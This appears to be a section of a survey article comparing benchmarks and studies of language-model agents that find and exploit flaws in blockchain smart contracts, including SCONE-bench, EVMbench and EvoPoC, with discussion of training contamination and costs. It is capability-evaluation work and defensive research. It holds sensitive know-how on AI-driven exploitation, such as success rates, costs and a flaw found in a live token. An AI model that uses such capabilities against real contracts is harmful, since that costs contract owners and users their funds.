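By late 2025, researchers had ways to address both main objections to Grogan's example. They chose contracts that thieves had hacked after a model's training cutoff, so that the model couldn't remember the answer. They also ran each attack on a private copy of the blockchain and counted it only if it made money, rather than accepting the model's claim that it would work. Most of these tests used agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, read the results and try again.

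### SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark from Anthropic and the research training programme MATS. It contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains. The cases come from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of scripts that reproduce past hacks.

Each agent received the contract's source code and balances, programming tools, and a million ether or BNB (the currency of Binance's blockchain) to trade with. It had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write an exploit, which counted if the agent ended with at least 0.1 ether or BNB more than it started with. Ten models were tested, and each model's best of eight attempts on a contract counted. Together they produced working exploits for 207 of the 405 contracts, worth $550.1 million in simulation. That is 51 percent, but it includes every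 contract for which any of up to 80 attempts succeeded.

The models could have read about many of those hacks in training, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts hacked after 1 March 2025. CyberInsider counted 34 of these. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, or 56 percent, worth $4.6 million. If the models had mainly been repeating what they had read, one would expect a much lower success rate than on the full set, unless the newer contracts happened to be easier.

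The March 2025 cutoff is too early for one of the three models, Opus 4.5. Xiao and colleagues give it a cutoff of 1 June 2025 and count its results only on contracts hacked after that. What appears to be an earlier wording, quoted in OODA Loop's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, gave March 2025 as the cutoff for every model, and CyberInsider wrote that this ensured none of them had seen the hacks in training. The correction has little effect on the findings, because Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts hacked after 1 June. *EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-5's cutoff at May 2024, well before March 2025. For Sonnet 4.5, the March date relies on Anthropic's own statement. Developers sometimes give the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable, and the training data can include some later material.

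The number of contracts is more informative than the money, because two of the 19 account for 92 percent of the $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues estimated that the models' simulated takings had doubled every 1.3 months over the past year, but that trend depends heavily on which models exploited those two contracts and how thoroughly.

### A search for unknown flaws

Because hacks become public so quickly, Xiao and colleagues accepted that some contamination might remain. Their next experiment used contracts with no reported flaws, so the models could not have memorized a hack. They started with about 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance's blockchain between April and October 2025 and kept the 2,849 that were recently traded tokens with published source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

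Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 made one attempt at each contract. Both found the same two flaws and exploited them in simulation for a total of $3,694. One contract let outsiders change figures they should only have been able to read, and the other did not check who was entitled to some fees.

| GPT-5's search | |
|---|---|
| Cost of all 2,849 runs | $3,476 |
| Average cost per run | $1.22 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
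| Average takings per exploit | $1,847 |
| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

The profit is tiny and doesn't account for the researchers' time. The experiment also doesn't show how many flaws the agents missed. But the two they found were real. Four days after the discovery, a thief independently took about $1,000 through one of them. An anonymous white hat rescued the money in the other contract. Finding these flaws is better evidence of analysis than any test on a past hack, although the agents could still have recognized familiar types of mistake.

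### Anthropic's 2026 update

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran an updated version of SCONE-bench on 12 hacks reported after 1 January 2026, which they give as the latest cutoff of any model in the comparison. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, again with eight attempts at each, and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its skill at developing exploits.

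Twelve contracts are a small sample, and Anthropic compared only its own models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics argue OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. Cheng and colleagues did not include GPT-5.5, so their results cannot show whether Mythos Preview was unusual, but they suggest that exploiting recently hacked contracts had become routine for at least one model.

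### The contamination dispute over EVMbench

OpenAI released its own test, EVMbench, in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It contains 120 flaws from 40 audits, mostly public contests in which independent auditors compete to find mistakes. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), the best agent in OpenAI's report found 45.6 percent of the flaws and exploited 72.2 percent of a smaller selection.

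OpenZeppelin (2026), the firm behind the 2023 Ethernaut test, objected that the models tested on EVMbench may have seen the answers in training, as Ragsdale and others had argued in response to Grogan. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025, and two of the best-performing models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had training cutoffs in May and August 2025. EVMbench's developers blocked web access so that models couldn't look up the audit reports, but a model could still have learned their contents in training.

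OpenZeppelin's researchers then checked audits from after August 2025, which models were least likely to remember from training. They concluded that four flaws listed there as "high severity" could not be exploited. One supposed attack needed a subtraction to wrap round below zero, as in Proof of Weak Hands Coin, but the contract used a newer version of Solidity that stops such a transaction. An agent that correctly dismissed these four flaws would lose marks. Four errors among 120 can shift a score by at most 3.3 percentage points, which could reorder closely ranked models but hardly changes the overall result. But OpenZeppelin had reviewed only part of the set and may have missed other errors. The firm was also preparing its own AI security work.

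Peng and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, collected 22 hacks that took place after mid-February 2026. They chose that date because every model they tested had been publicly released by then, so the test doesn't rely on stated training cutoffs. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's. SCONE-bench's hacks from March to July 2025 would not meet it for any of the three models, because GPT-5 was released on 7 August 2025 and the two Claude models came out later.

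On these new hacks, Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of 20 cases, or 65 percent, compared with 47.5 percent when Peng and colleagues ran it on EVMbench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored lower on the new hacks, with 30 percent compared with 37.5 percent on EVMbench. The two sets also differ in that each hack involved one flaw, while most EVMbench audits list several. Still, Opus 4.6 could evidently recognize a flaw without an old audit report.

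*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found a clearer effect. It split 541 hacks at the start of 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly named the type of flaw and the function containing it for 36.3 percent of the older hacks and 20.9 percent of the newer ones. Its score for exploiting flaws fell less, from 44.9 to 38.8 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to wide discussion of old hacks, which they say helps a model name a flaw more than it helps it write a working attack. If they are right, an answer like the one Grogan posted is especially vulnerable to contamination.

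However, newer contracts may simply be harder. Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, among other models, and state that every model's cutoff came before the newer hacks, but this conflicts with OpenZeppelin's dates for those two. Some of the "new" hacks may therefore have been in the training data, and the real effect of contamination could be larger.

### Tests in which agents mostly failed

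Peng and colleagues also asked five agents to exploit the contracts from their 22 hacks, with six hours for each. None of the 110 runs made a profit, including those of Opus 4.6, which had identified most of the flaws. The researchers observed that agents gave up after repeated failures or could not combine the necessary steps. They concluded, contrary to EVMbench's developers, that finding a flaw is not the main obstacle.

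Liang and colleagues' system, EvoPoC, gives a language model structured notes on how financial contracts work, how they fail and how attackers have exploited similar ones. The headline result is 85 successful exploits out of 88 past hacks, but with GPT-5 as its language model, the system achieved 69. When the researchers removed the notes, GPT-5 found 16 of the flaws and exploited none.

All but four of those 88 hacks were public before the cutoff that Liang and colleagues give for GPT-5. So even if GPT-5 had been trained on accounts of them, it could not reproduce the attacks from that alone. Liang and colleagues designed the stripped-down version to measure how much their notes contributed, not to get the best out of GPT-5, so the zero is not a general limit on what GPT-5 can do unaided. In Anthropic's search, GPT-5 also had no such notes, and it exploited two flaws that nobody had described.

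In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (August 2026), Huang, Ji and colleagues tested a way of deploying contracts that makes automated scanning harder. For comparison, they first ran three agents, built on GLM 5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 387 ordinary contracts from SCONE-bench. The agents fully identified the known flaw in 23.5 percent of runs, or 42.3 percent if partly correct answers are included. This result looks much worse than that of Anthropic's original test, even though the models are newer and the contracts come from the same collection.

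### Why the figures differ

| Test | What agents received | Time and attempts | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Source code, balances and starting funds | 60 minutes, best of eight | Profit of at least 0.1 ether or BNB | 19 of 34 recent hacks, three models together |
| Peng and colleagues | A copy of the blockchain from just before the hack, no hints | Six hours | Any net profit | None of 22, for each of five agents |
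| Huang, Jiang and colleagues | The contract's address, and the type and location of the flaw | 30 minutes, repeated checks allowed | Share of the original thief's profit | 43.7%, best agent |
| Huang, Ji and colleagues | The contract's address | 45 minutes, one run | A report covering every listed fact about the flaw | 23.5%, average of three agents |

The widest gap is between Anthropic's results and those of Peng and colleagues. Different working conditions probably explain a good part of it. Anthropic's agents had useful data in the prompt, a large sum to trade with, a tool for finding the best exchange route, and eight attempts. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the necessary tokens themselves. A weaker model cannot explain the gap, because Opus 4.6 is the successor to Opus 4.5, which had exploited 13 of 20. Peng and colleagues' agents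 all scored zero, which is a little suspicious given that nearly all of them could identify the flaw in six of the 22 cases. Something in the test environment may have made success harder than it would be for a real attacker.

In the August 2026 study, effort seems to matter as much as scoring. On contracts with a simple structure, GPT-5.5 made about ten tool calls each, which cost roughly 13 cents. Huang, Jiang and colleagues spent $2.39 per case when the same model had to produce a working exploit. An agent that only has to write a report can stop at the first plausible flaw, but one that has to make money finds out if its idea fails and can try another. Huang, Ji and colleagues also gave full credit only for the flaw on record, while Anthropic counted any profitable exploit in its test.

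### From one paste to an agent

Grogan's experiment had almost none of these tools. An agent that gets a step wrong sees an error message or an unchanged balance. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that agents often made no profit for most of a run, then got a small trial attack to work and quickly scaled it up. GPT-4 could not run code, so it had no opportunity to correct its attack in this way.

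Like Grogan's test, the tests behind the success rates in the table above still used only contracts that thieves had already exploited. Those rates therefore apply to contracts with a serious flaw, not to ordinary contracts, which may have none.

A small trial by Liang and colleagues comes closest to Grogan's test of pasting a contract into GPT-4. They gave GPT-5, a model two years newer, one flawed token contract and asked it to find the problem, explain it and write an exploit. In five runs, GPT-5 named the type of flaw every time and explained the cause correctly three times, but it never devised a workable attack.

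These studies provide little evidence about GPT-4 itself, since none of them reports a result for the version Grogan used. Xiao and colleagues reported that agents from a year before their study succeeded on only 2 percent of the recent hacks. Those agents had tools and very probably used newer models than the GPT-4 of March 2023, so that model probably could not have done much better from a chat window. It might have done better with expert help. EvoPoC exploited 70 of its 88 cases when it ran on GPT-4o, a fairly close successor.

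Grogan's prediction that AI would make contracts safer has gained more support. A developer can afford to check a contract many times before deploying it, because each run costs little more than a dollar. EvoPoC also found 16 previously unknown flaws that developers confirmed or fixed. But thieves can run the same checks on contracts that nobody can change. Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers of either contract in which their agents found a new flaw. Huang, Ji and colleagues cite the security firm Halborn, which reported signs that a language model had helped steal more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer in November 2025.

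Repairing contracts has proved harder than attacking them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues asked agents to fix 94 contracts whose design allowed changes, and reported a best success rate of 23.4 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked the original attack 98.9 percent of the time, but only 1.1 percent also left the contract working for ordinary users.
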